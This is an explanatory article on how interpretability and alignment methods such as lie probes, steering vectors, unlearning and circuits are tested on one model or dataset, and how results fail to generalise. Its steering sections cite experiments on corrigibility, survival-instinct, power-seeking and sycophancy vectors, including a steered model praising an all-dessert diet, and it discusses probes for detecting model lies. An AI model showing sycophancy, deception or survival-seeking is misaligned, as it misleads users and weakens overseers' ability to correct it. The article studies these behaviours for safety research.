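# Testing interpretability and alignment methods on a single model or dataset

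## What a test of an alignment method covers

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the network predicts text well. Nobody sets these numbers by hand, so researchers have to investigate what the network has learned. Interpretability is the field that does this by examining the network from the inside. Alignment research tries to make models behave as people intend, and it draws many of its tools from interpretability, such as detectors that use a model's internal state to flag false statements.

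Researchers first test a new method on particular models and texts. Other people then want to rely on it for later models, other languages and requests that nobody anticipated. A test case is one combination of model, dataset and prompt format. Single-exemplar validation means supporting a general claim about a method with evidence from only one model, one dataset or one family of prompts. The strength of this evidence depends on what the experiment held fixed and how broad the claim is.

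### Inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for every token. These vectors, called activations, are ordered lists of numbers, often several thousand entries long. They change with each input, whereas the model's parameters stay fixed after training.

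The activations that matter most here belong to the residual stream, a running total that the model keeps for each token. It starts as a vector that stands for the token itself. Each layer then adds two things to it: the output of an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and the output of a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

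$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its part. They credit this view of the transformer to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It has a practical consequence. Because everything enters the stream by addition, a researcher can read the total at any layer, or add a vector of their own and watch how the output changes.

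### Four kinds of method

A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. They commonly compute it by taking the average activation over prompts that show a behaviour, such as refusing a request, and subtracting the average over prompts that do not. They then replace the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ with $\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ sets its strength.

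A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a property, such as whether a statement is false. Researchers start with a set of labelled inputs and train the probe to predict each input's label from the activations (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). A linear probe is a single direction, and its score is the sum of the activations weighted by that direction's entries.

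Unlearning removes chosen knowledge or abilities from a trained model, such as knowledge useful for making a biological weapon. Developers want to keep the model's other abilities, so they have to test those as well as check that the chosen ones are gone.

A circuit is a set of model components, such as attention heads and MLPs, that researchers say carry out one task together. To find one, they choose a task and a dataset that exercises it, alter components individually or in groups, and keep those that disrupt the model's performance when altered. The dataset therefore helps define the circuit before anyone tests it.

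### What a test holds fixed

To illustrate the parts of a test, suppose a team wants to build a lie detector for model A. The team writes 1,000 short statements about where cities are, half true ("Lyon is in France") and half false ("Lyon is in Japan"). It runs them through the model and records the residual stream at the last token of each statement, at layer 16 of 32. Then it trains a linear probe on 800 of the statements and tests it on the other 200.

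| Held fixed | In the example | A change that calls for a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Model instance | Model A | The next version of A, or another developer's model |
| Dataset | Statements about city locations | Statements about chemistry, or excerpts from negotiations |
| Prompt format | A bare sentence | The same sentence as an answer in a chat |
| Seed | One random start for the probe, one for model A's own training | Another random start for either |
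| Hyperparameters | Layer 16, last token, a linear probe | Layer 20, or an average over all tokens |
| Metric | AUROC | Share of lies caught at a fixed alarm threshold |

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, starting parameters and training dataset. Two training runs that differ only in their seed, which sets the random starting parameters, therefore produce two model instances. A model family, such as Llama 3, is a looser grouping of models from one developer that share most of their design and training data.

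Prompt format is easy to overlook. Chat models come with a template that puts markers around each turn of the conversation, but an experimenter can leave it out. For example, Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, gave three chat models plain text without the template. This was sensible for their question, but the format differs from the one that users of a chat assistant produce.

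Hyperparameters are settings that the researcher chooses rather than fits to the data. The same raw value may not suit every model. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, the variance of the activations within a class of texts, averaged over dimensions, was about 0.01 in the Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in the Gemma model, so a setting expressed in those units could suit one model and be meaningless in the other. For a given model, Barez and colleagues propose measuring sensitivity as the gap between the best and worst result over reasonable settings, divided by the mean. If the lie probe scored 0.98, 0.90 and 0.70 at three layers, its sensitivity would be 0.28 / 0.86, or about 0.33, which readers could not calculate if the paper reported only the 0.98.

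### Reading an AUROC score

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the chance that a detector scores a random positive above a random negative. Medicine uses the same measure for diagnostic tests. *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values*, a guide to clinical diagnosis, traces its equivalence to a standard rank statistic to a 1982 paper by Hanley and McNeil.

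For a lie probe, the positives are the false statements. Suppose the probe gives three false statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three true ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The false statement has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of one false and one true statement, all except the pair scored 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tends to score true statements higher than false ones. Reversing the order of the scores in this example would lower the AUROC to 1/9.

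AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can make a detector look better than it is. With a threshold of 0.5, this probe flags two of the three false statements and one true one. If a new prompt format adds 0.5 to every score, the AUROC is still 0.89, but the probe flags all six statements. A team that plans to use a fixed threshold has to test that threshold as well.

A measurement that ranks examples in reverse is still useful to someone with labelled samples, because they can flip its sign. *Robust assignment of cancer subtypes from expression data*, a paper on classifying tumours by gene activity, therefore takes the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC as a measurement's performance. The user of a lie detector has no labels for the statements that matter, so they can't tell whether the sign needs flipping for those statements.

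### What the lie probe's result supports

If the invented probe reaches an AUROC of 0.98 on its 200 held-out statements, the result supports a narrow claim that a linear probe at layer 16 of model A can separate true from false for bare statements about city locations. The held-out statements are in-distribution, meaning that they resemble the data the team used to build the probe, so the claim extends to other statements of the same sort. Data that differ from the building data are out-of-distribution. They can differ in many ways, such as topic, language or format, and success with one kind of difference is little evidence of success with the others.

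Even the narrow claim doesn't establish which property the probe detects. In the example, a statement is true exactly when it names a city and a country that belong together, so the probe could have learned either property. Adding the word "not" makes it possible to tell which. "Lyon is not in France" is false although Lyon and France belong together, while "Lyon is not in Japan" is true. A probe that had learned only the association would rank these negated statements backwards, with an AUROC near 0. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probes run a considerable risk of finding such accidental correlations because activations have so many dimensions. They recommend out-of-distribution tests that vary the features relevant to the task.

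Calling the tool a lie probe also overstates the result. The researchers typed the false statements, and model A only processed them. To test for lies, the team would need examples in which a model produces a falsehood while its activations carry the correct answer.

The result also does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such claims on a three-rung ladder taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association, which here means that certain activations go together with falsehood. The second is intervention, which means that changing the activations changes what the model does. The third is counterfactual and concerns whether, on one particular input, a change would have led to a different output. Evidence from one rung does not establish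 a claim on a higher one. The lie probe provides evidence only of association. A steering experiment would provide evidence about intervention, but only for the prompts that the team tried, so even with stronger causal evidence, the team would still need more varied test cases.

Claims in published papers are often worded more strongly than the evidence supports. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method supported. They attributed this to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings. One recurring pattern was stating a finding from a single data distribution as if it held more widely.

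### Three kinds of generality

"The method generalises" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the rest.

The recipe may generalise, meaning that another team can follow the same steps in model B, with its own activations and labels, and obtain a probe that works there. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) describes this rebuilding from scratch as the usual practice. For unlearning, the natural question about a new model is whether the recipe works there, because unlearning produces an altered network rather than a part that could be moved to another model.

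Alternatively, the finished vector or probe may itself generalise, without new labels. Within model A, this means applying it to new topics and formats. It can't be applied directly to model B, however good it is, because, as Sadeghi and Becker explain, two models' activations lie in spaces with different dimensions and bases, so the 500th entry of a vector in A has no particular relation to the 500th entry in B. A researcher must first fit a map from one space to the other, using both models' activations on the same texts. If the vector or probe then fails, the fault may lie in the map or in the tool itself. The same problem can arise between two points in one model's training. According to Barez and colleagues, a probe fitted at one point degrades at another.

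The third possibility is that the scientific conclusion generalises, for instance that language models represent truth as a direction in their activations. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak and strong forms of the idea that models converge. In the weak form, separately trained models arrive at similar algorithms but may encode them differently. In the strong form, their internal representations also converge. They find that patterns recurring across models support the weak form. They find less support for the strong form, because the similarity measures behind it have proved fragile. If only the weak form holds, a complete understanding of one model might not carry over to another.

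The lie probe shows that one of these can hold while another fails. The recipe might give an AUROC of 0.98 in ten models while the conclusion about truth is wrong in all ten, because each probe learned which cities and countries go together. Or every model might represent truth as a direction, but model A's probe would still be useless in model B without a map between the two models' activations.

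### One model and models in general

A claim about language models in general needs different evidence from a claim about one model. Trott compares the general claim to one in psychology, where researchers study a sample of people to learn about a population. Interpretability researchers rarely say which population of models they mean. The models available to study are also not a random sample of that population, since companies and research groups built them for their own purposes.

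Even the narrowest of the intermediate claims, one about a training procedure, covers more than a single network. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) separate statements about a trained model from statements about the procedure that produced it. They trained 25 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, which differed in their random starting parameters and in the order of the training data. On most tasks the original BERT fell within the range of the copies. On a task that involves judging whether two questions mean the same thing, it beat all 25, and on a reading-comprehension benchmark it did worse than they did. Small differences in the training set-up may explain part of this, but someone with only the original could not have noticed that it was unusual. Such comparisons are rare because they take so much computation. Each copy took about four and a half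 days to train on 16 specialised chips, and BERT is tiny by current standards.

Researchers can widen a claim step by step by testing it on more models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of how attention heads handle ambiguous words, repeated its experiments on other seeds of a 14-million-parameter model and then its full analysis on a 410-million-parameter one. Both models belong to Pythia, a family of open research models, so the result is stronger evidence about Pythia than about models from other developers. Researchers making a general claim must decide how many instances to sample and, if the claim is about circuits, in which respects two circuits have to match.

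A company with one product has some reason to test a safety tool only on its own model, since it doesn't need to know about other models and automated tools could repeat the analysis for each new release. But it still has to find out whether a tool such as a lie probe works on what its customers write. Trott grants that generality doesn't matter to someone who wants to describe a single model, but argues that making sense of the many results from automated tools would still require a theory of which models resemble each other.

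Replication, a new test of a published claim, can use the same test cases to check whether the original result was an accident or an error, or new ones to measure how widely the claim holds. A failure on new cases can narrow the claim's scope without overturning the original result. Results on a new model seldom match the old ones exactly, so it helps to decide beforehand what will count as agreement. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of how analysts' choices affect the circuit they find, used one model and one task. Before any run on a second model, the study published the analysis plan, a reduced grid of 924 combinations of settings, and the criteria for calling the outcome a replication or a refutation.

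## How often methods are tested on one model or dataset

No one appears to have published a count of how many models, datasets or prompt formats a typical steering, probing or unlearning paper covers. Researchers have measured related things, such as how capable the models in interpretability papers are and how many successes a paper displays. Their figures suggest that narrow testing is common, but they don't show what share of methods were validated on only one model or dataset.

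### Counts for language models

Sharkey and colleagues make the broadest claim, that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability research, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a network, has studied just three model families: convolutional image models, BERT-based text models and GPT-based text models. These families are types of architecture, much broader than a family such as Llama 3, so a study of ten chat models from five developers could fall entirely within the GPT group. The claim is a judgement by specialists and isn't based on a count. It supports the worry that when nearly everyone studies transformers, nobody can tell which findings are specific to transformers.

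Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, tallied the largest models studied in papers cited by a survey of interpretability. They started with all 411 cited works and removed those that ran no experiments on models, appeared before 2019, or used only closed, custom-built or non-transformer models, which left 184 papers. For each paper, they recorded the largest open-weight model studied (one whose parameters anyone can download) and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40%. In 2019–2020 the median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large.

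This tally shows that researchers mostly studied models much weaker than the ones people were using. It doesn't show how many models each paper tested, because it includes only the largest model from each. The team had no MMLU scores for a few models, mainly relatives of BERT, so it estimated those scores from models of similar size.

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers on steering. It found little evidence on whether steering can control long answers or multi-turn conversations. It also reports that steering becomes less effective when the system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's text, differs between the data used to build the steering vector and the data used to test it. Papers that introduced a method mainly reported the concepts it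 could steer, while more neutral investigations often found concepts it could not.

In the same survey, Wehner and colleagues collected the papers that compared steering with prompting, and steering did better in about three quarters of them. They caution that most of these comparisons come from papers about steering methods, which biases the count in steering's favour. AxBench, a benchmark that put several steering methods and prompting through the same tests, found prompting better at producing the concrete concepts it covered. Adding up the published results would therefore have given the opposite impression.

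### The genomics mapping study

The largest count of testing practice comes from another field. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, examined how researchers check interpretability methods on models of DNA, RNA and proteins. They searched Web of Science, a database of scientific literature, for abstracts containing at least one term each for interpretability, genomics and machine learning. The search returned 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, ten worked examples and had it extract the same set of facts from the full text of each paper, then check its answers against the paper. One author read 100 randomly chosen papers and agreed with the model's answers 98% of the time.

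They found that 86% of the papers used a single interpretability method, without comparing it with another or explaining the choice. Nearly half relied on visual inspection, in which someone looks at the regions the method highlights and judges whether they make biological sense. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, tested an interpretation in a laboratory. Most papers showed one to three successful cases, typically without disclosing whether the authors had looked at others or whether any had failed. The coding rules for failures were fairly generous, since a paper that discussed the limitations of its interpretability results counted as reporting a failure.

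The search terms weaken the figures. They included "attention mechanism" and "feature importance", which many authors use to describe how they built a model even when they have no particular interest in explaining it. In some of the 3,575 papers, researchers may therefore have had little reason to test an interpretability method thoroughly.

None of the percentages can be carried over to language models. The 86% refers to methods per paper, whereas the concern with a steering vector or a lie probe is how many models and datasets each method is tested on. Many of the genomics papers also used interpretability to answer a biological question rather than to propose a method for others to adopt. The habit of showing a few successes and leaving out the rest is more directly comparable, because Wehner and colleagues also describe it in steering papers.

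Zhou and colleagues then ran an experiment that shows what such habits can hide. They trained three genomic models to predict whether a transcription factor, a protein that helps switch genes on and off, attaches to a given stretch of DNA. They repeated this for five transcription factors. They applied five interpretability methods, which score each DNA letter by its influence on the prediction. Biologists know where these proteins attach, so the team could measure how much the highest-scoring stretch overlapped the true site, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

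On one of the models, all five methods did reasonably well for a protein called CTCF, with median overlaps above 0.5. For MAX and GATA1, the medians were between 0.2 and 0.4. For SP1 and TBP, which attach in regions with an unusual mix of DNA letters, the overlap was close to zero for the vast majority of sequences. A team that had tested only CTCF could have reported success with any of the five methods. Zhou and colleagues had picked both CTCF and MAX as easy cases in which any valid method should succeed, so the low overlap for MAX suggests that researchers can't always tell in advance which test cases are easy.

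### A selection of original studies

Four papers illustrate narrow testing. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2023) described a circuit that completes sentences with the name of the person who receives something. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that computes a steering vector from pairs of prompts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) looked for a simple algorithm inside a chat model in *Interpretability at Scale*. Templeton and colleagues (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to a commercial model in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set.

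For contrast, the table also includes the genomics experiment and *A Toy Model of Universality*, in which Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained many small networks on one kind of algebra problem to see whether they all learned the same solution. These six studies were hand-picked, so the table can't show how common narrow testing is.

| Study | What the authors examined | Models in the main result |
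|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | A circuit for one language task | GPT-2 small |
| Panickssery and colleagues | A steering method | Llama 2 |
| Wu, Geiger and colleagues | A simple algorithm inside a chat model | Alpaca-7B, a descendant of Llama |
| Templeton and colleagues | Features found by sparse autoencoders | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Chughtai and colleagues | Whether networks learn the same solution | Small networks with several architectures and many seeds |
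| Zhou and colleagues | Agreement between interpretability methods and biology | Three genomic models, each on five proteins |

The first four studies each concentrate on one model family, and their full titles include the model's name, which makes their scope clear. People who later refer to "the indirect-object circuit" or "steering vectors" without mentioning a model are often broadening the original claim.

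### Why tests stay narrow

Testing a method broadly takes many runs because the numbers of models, datasets and prompt formats multiply. Five models, four datasets and three prompt formats make 60 test cases, and each may need its own search over layers and strengths. Large models also need a lot of memory. At the usual precision each parameter takes two bytes, so GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, needs about a quarter of a gigabyte, and a model with 70 billion needs 140 gigabytes, which is more than one high-end processor holds. According to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, well-equipped laboratories can manage models of that size, but larger ones are much harder to work with. A model with 530 billion parameters takes up about a terabyte, so researchers have to split it across several machines and adapt their experimental code to the split.

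Some methods also need expensive tools that must be built separately for each model. A sparse autoencoder, for example, is trained on the activations of one network, so studying another network generally requires training another autoencoder. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of methods that describe a model's components in words, cites this cost as a barrier to reproducing results, especially in universities, along with the cost of the commercial models that researchers often use to write and grade the descriptions. The survey also notes that the vast majority of the research it covers used English-language models and texts.

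Limited computing power explains the use of small models better than it explains the use of a single model family. A team that can run a Llama model with 8 billion parameters can also run models of similar size from other developers on the same hardware. Testing these extra models mostly takes more of the researchers' time, and how much more depends partly on the tools available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say researchers commonly either write special code to read or change activations at chosen points in a particular network, or use a custom version of the network with access points built in. Both approaches tie the experiment to one implementation, so another group has to recreate the set-up before it can repeat the work. Their software, NNsight, separates the description of an experiment from the system that runs the model, and a companion service runs the experiment on shared copies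 of large open models.

They also argue that engineering obstacles help explain why so many papers still used weak models after stronger open ones had appeared. That is plausible, but their tally doesn't show whether researchers were held back by obstacles or preferred weaker models. Some researchers chose small models deliberately. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues described a shift in the field towards toy models that are easier to interpret, and towards analysing individual circuits in detail by hand. This is an efficient way to study all networks if different networks learn similar things. Their small networks shared a general algorithm, but the details differed between random seeds, and they concluded that interpreting a single network was not enough.

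Outsiders can't use steering or probing on the most capable commercial models, because both methods require activations, and companies keep the parameters secret and don't expose activations through their paid interfaces. An independent group can test sparse autoencoders on an open model, but it can't repeat the work of Templeton and colleagues on Claude 3 Sonnet unless Anthropic, which owns the model, gives it access. Sharkey and colleagues add that companies publish more selectively than universities and often have a financial interest in the results.

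Suitable data are also scarce. According to *RepBench* (2026), a project to standardise data for steering and probing, researchers in this area still rely on synthetic examples made for each paper. The project reviewed 13,427 papers about benchmarks and sorted what they measure into 182 categories that a probe might target. Only 94 had enough usable text, so a researcher testing a probe for one of the other 88 would have had trouble finding existing examples.

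The evidence that researchers get little reward for replications and null results is indirect, because none of these surveys measured how reviewers or employers treat such work. They do show that checks tend to appear in separate papers by people who set out to find faults. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) audited ten interpretability papers to see whether they stated the assumptions behind their causal claims. None had a section that did so, and only two clearly distinguished a good test score from proof of the mechanism. Both were written mainly to criticise existing methods. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, so the proportions are weak evidence about the field as a whole. A follow-up with 30 papers also found no such section, but its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could easily have missed one.

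Narrow testing is more misleading when failures go unpublished. Suppose a method works on 30% of models. Ten teams each try it on one model, three succeed, and only those three publish. Readers then see three successes on three different models and no failures. If each team had instead committed to publishing results on three models, and the outcomes were independent, each team's chance of three successes would have been under 3% (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Most of the ten papers would have reported mixed results. Testing on three models from one family would be a weaker safeguard, because a method is likely to work on all or none of the models that share much of their design and training data.

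### What a first demonstration has to show

Testing on one model can be reasonable, because a claim that something is possible needs only one example. If adding a vector changes how often Llama 2 agrees with its user, at least one language model can be steered in this way, even if the method fails on others. Requiring ten models from the start would also favour rich laboratories and discourage people from trying strange ideas, most of which will fail on the first model. Others can test an idea more widely once it looks promising, as one group did when it retried several steering methods on 36 models.

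The defence holds only if the one example is sound. The work of Makelov and colleagues (2024), one of the two critical papers in Lin and Liu's audit, shows how an example can mislead. Researchers often test whether a direction in a model's activations carries some information by changing the activations along it and watching the output. According to Lin and Liu, Makelov and colleagues did this with what seemed to be the right direction and got the expected change. They then got the same change from a second direction at right angles to the first, so the original result had not shown that the first direction was the one that mattered. Testing the method on more models would not have exposed this, because the same misleading result could have appeared in every model.

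The defence also applies only to the claim that something is possible. The original researchers may have no duty to show more than that, but somebody has to test a lie probe on a product's own model and users before relying on it. Replication seems to earn little credit, so a developer can't assume that anyone has already done this.

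## Steering vectors across inputs, prompts and concepts

Contrastive activation addition is a simple way to make a steering vector. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, where they tested it on seven behaviours in one model family and reported average effects. Other researchers then tested it on dozens of behaviours and measured its effect on each input. They found that a vector that works well on average can still shift the model's behaviour the wrong way on many inputs.

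### How contrastive activation addition works

The method starts from multiple-choice questions with two answers, only one of which shows the behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives the example of a question about short-sightedness, which offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. The researcher makes two copies of the prompt, one ending with the letter of the impatient answer and the other with the letter of the patient one. The copies are otherwise identical, so subtracting one copy's activation from the other's should cancel whatever they share, such as the topic and the wording.

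The model reads both copies, and the researcher records the residual stream at the answer letter. The steering vector is the average difference over the whole dataset $D$:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D}\left[a_L(x,y^+) - a_L(x,y^-)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y^+$ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, $y^-$ is the other letter, and $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$. To steer the model, researchers add $\lambda v$ to the layer-$L$ activation of every token after the user's prompt. A positive multiplier $\lambda$ should produce more of the behaviour and a negative one less.

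Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one. They chose the layer and reported results using the same 50 held-out questions per behaviour, which may slightly inflate the reported effects.

In the larger model, adding the vector for corrigibility (here, willingness to accept changes to its goals) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83. Adding the vector for survival instinct raised it from 0.35 to 0.63. The vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, had little effect. Both adding and subtracting it lowered the probability, from 0.63 to 0.60 and 0.56 respectively. Sycophancy was easier to steer in free-form answers. With a multiplier of 2, the smaller model told a user that eating only dessert was a great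 idea, and with a multiplier of −2 it advised against it. Larger multipliers made the text worse, so the team used a limited range of multipliers.

An average over 50 questions doesn't show how each question's result changed. A rise of 0.26 could mean that every result rose by about that much, or that most rose by more while others fell.

### A positive average with a wrong-way input

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose activations have only two entries, and a researcher builds a vector from four questions.

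| Question | Activation with matching answer | Activation with other answer | Difference | Effect of adding $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 3) | (1, 2) | (4, 1) | 9 |
| 2 | (4, 2) | (1, 3) | (3, −1) | 5 |
| 3 | (4, 4) | (1, 2) | (3, 2) | 8 |
| 4 | (1, 4) | (3, 2) | (−2, 2) | −2 |

The four differences add up to (8, 4), so their mean, the steering vector, is $v = (2, 1)$. We assume that on each question the model favours the matching answer more as its activation moves along that question's difference. The effect of adding $v$ with a multiplier of 1 is then the dot product of $v$ with the difference. For question 1 this is $2 \times 4 + 1 \times 1 = 9$, and for question 4 it is $2 \times (-2) + 1 \times 2 = -2$. The average effect is 5, but on question 4 the vector makes the matching answer less likely.

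Under this assumption, the average could not have been negative. The average of the dot products equals the dot product of $v$ with the mean difference, which is $v$ itself, so it is always the squared length of $v$ (here $2^2 + 1^2 = 5$). On the questions used to build the vector, the average would therefore be positive however scattered the differences were. Real models process the added vector through many more layers, and researchers test on new questions, so the average can be zero or negative. Even so, a positive average is weak evidence that steering works on any particular input.

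### Forty datasets and two models

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to report how the effect of steering varies from input to input. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 datasets, most of them from a collection of test questions written by a language model. The datasets covered political and religious views, personality traits, and risky tendencies such as seeking power. The team used two chat models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion), which differ in developer, size and training data.

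They measured a model's leaning as the logit of the matching answer minus the logit of the other one. Logits are the raw scores a model gives to possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. They recorded the leaning at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line, and called its slope steerability. For example, if the leaning rises steadily from −1 at a multiplier of −1 to 2 at a multiplier of 1, steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of its intended effect.

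Every dataset contained a wide range of slopes, including negative ones. In several, almost half the inputs moved the wrong way. In some of the weaker datasets, such as the one on short-sighted rewards, the inputs fell into two clusters, so the typical value lay between them and described few inputs. The team checked whether it had steered the worst datasets at a poor layer, but the layer it had used was already the best one for almost all of them.

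Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the matching answer was labelled "A" or "B", so that the vector would not just encode the letter. The models were still easier to steer when the matching answer had a particular letter, which was "B" on one dataset about corrigibility and "A" on one about self-awareness. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", the models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes", though this also varied by dataset.

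This bias differs from the familiar tendency of language models to prefer a certain letter. A model with that tendency starts closer to A, for example, whatever the question, and researchers can correct for it by adjusting the scores. That adjustment does not remove the bias that Tan and colleagues found, because theirs is in how far the vector moves the model. Balancing the training data had not prevented it either. On some datasets, the letter and the choice of "Yes" or "No" explained much of the variation between inputs, but on others most of the variation remained unexplained.

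The datasets that were easy to steer in one model were mostly easy to steer in the other. The rank correlation between the two models was 0.77, where 1 would mean that the datasets fell in the same order. The orderings were similar in two more models, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 70 billion. For this method and these questions, testing a new behaviour was therefore more informative than testing a new model. A team that tested one easy behaviour on all four models would have seen repeated success and learned little about the behaviours that are hard to steer.

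### When the prompt changes

People who use a steering vector will apply it under instructions that its makers did not have in mind. To imitate this, Tan and colleagues added sentences to the system prompt or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. For a dataset about whether the model thinks humans are watching it, one such sentence was "You believe you are being watched by humans." They then compared a vector $v_A$ from one prompt setting $A$ with a vector $v_B$ built for the new setting $B$:

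$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, D_B)}{s(v_B, D_B)}$$

In this formula, $s$ is steerability and $D_B$ is the dataset with the new prompts. If the old vector has a slope of 0.8 in the new setting and the purpose-built one has a slope of 1.0, relative steerability is 0.8. This division distinguishes a vector that transfers badly from a setting where no vector works well. They also gave all the vectors for a dataset the same length, so that a longer vector would not appear better just because it pushed harder.

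The vectors often transferred fairly well. Datasets that were easy to steer in the original setting were mostly also easy to steer under changed prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. There is therefore reason to expect that a vector that works will still work when the instructions change. But the average effect was smaller under the new prompts, particularly in Qwen, and a few datasets did much better or worse than their original results suggested. The rank correlation also doesn't measure how many individual inputs move in the wrong direction.

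Steering vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly in the two settings, although the relationship was weak (the rank correlation between the difference in behaviour and relative steerability was −0.26 in Llama and −0.46 in Qwen). This is inconvenient for safety uses, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

All these measurements come from multiple-choice questions. Tan and colleagues chose that format because it gives an objective score, and earlier work had found that multiple-choice results generally agree with free-form ones. They acknowledge that tests on free text would be more useful in practice. Panickssery and colleagues' sycophancy results are a reason for caution, since that vector had little effect on multiple-choice answers but a visible effect on a written answer.

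### Predicting which vectors will be unreliable

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs in the data used to build a vector that the vector would be unreliable. They used 36 of the multiple-choice datasets with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, building each vector from 250 questions and testing it on 500 others. Steering had the opposite of its intended effect on about a third of all inputs, but the share ranged from 3% for the best dataset to 50% for the worst. Braun's master's thesis describes the same experiments at greater length.

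One warning sign is disagreement among the individual differences. For each training question $i$, let $d_i$ be the activation with the matching answer minus the activation with the other answer. Directional agreement is the average cosine between these differences and the steering vector:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i\cdot v}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Two vectors have a cosine of 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In the invented example, the four cosines are 0.98, 0.71, 0.99 and −0.32, which average 0.59. Question 4 is the outlier, with the only negative cosine.

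The other sign is overlap between the two groups of activations along the steering direction. Each activation's position is its dot product with $v$. The separation is the distance between the two group averages, divided by a typical spread within the groups:

$$d' = \frac{\lvert \mu_+ - \mu_-\rvert}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2+\sigma_-^2)}}$$

In the example, the activations with matching answers have positions 13, 10, 12 and 6, and the others have 4, 5, 4 and 8. The averages are 10.25 and 5.25, and $d'$ is about 2.25. The groups overlap because question 4 has its matching answer at 6 and its other answer at 8.

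Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and clearer separation both went with larger average effects and fewer inputs that moved in the wrong direction. A researcher can calculate agreement and separation before steering, from the activations used to build the vector. These measures are useful for comparing candidate vectors, but neither work gives a tested cut-off above which a vector is safe to use. The evidence comes from one model and one question format. Braun and colleagues expected the measures to apply to related methods such as function vectors, but did not check.

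Braun and colleagues found no clearly best kind of training prompt for improving a weak steering vector. They compared seven kinds, which varied in whether they included the answer letter, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. The resulting vectors performed similarly, although they often pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Depending on the kind of prompt, steering moved between 29% and 43% of inputs the wrong way. On the six hardest datasets, it moved about half of inputs the wrong way, and vectors from some kinds of prompt had a negative average effect.

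In this comparison, prompts with instructions or worked examples produced differences whose directions agreed much more closely, but the vectors were no more reliable. This is probably because every positive prompt in such a set shares the same added text, as does every negative prompt, so the differences look alike whether or not they capture the behaviour. Directional agreement is therefore useful for comparing behaviours with one kind of prompt, but rewriting the prompts to raise it doesn't improve the vector.

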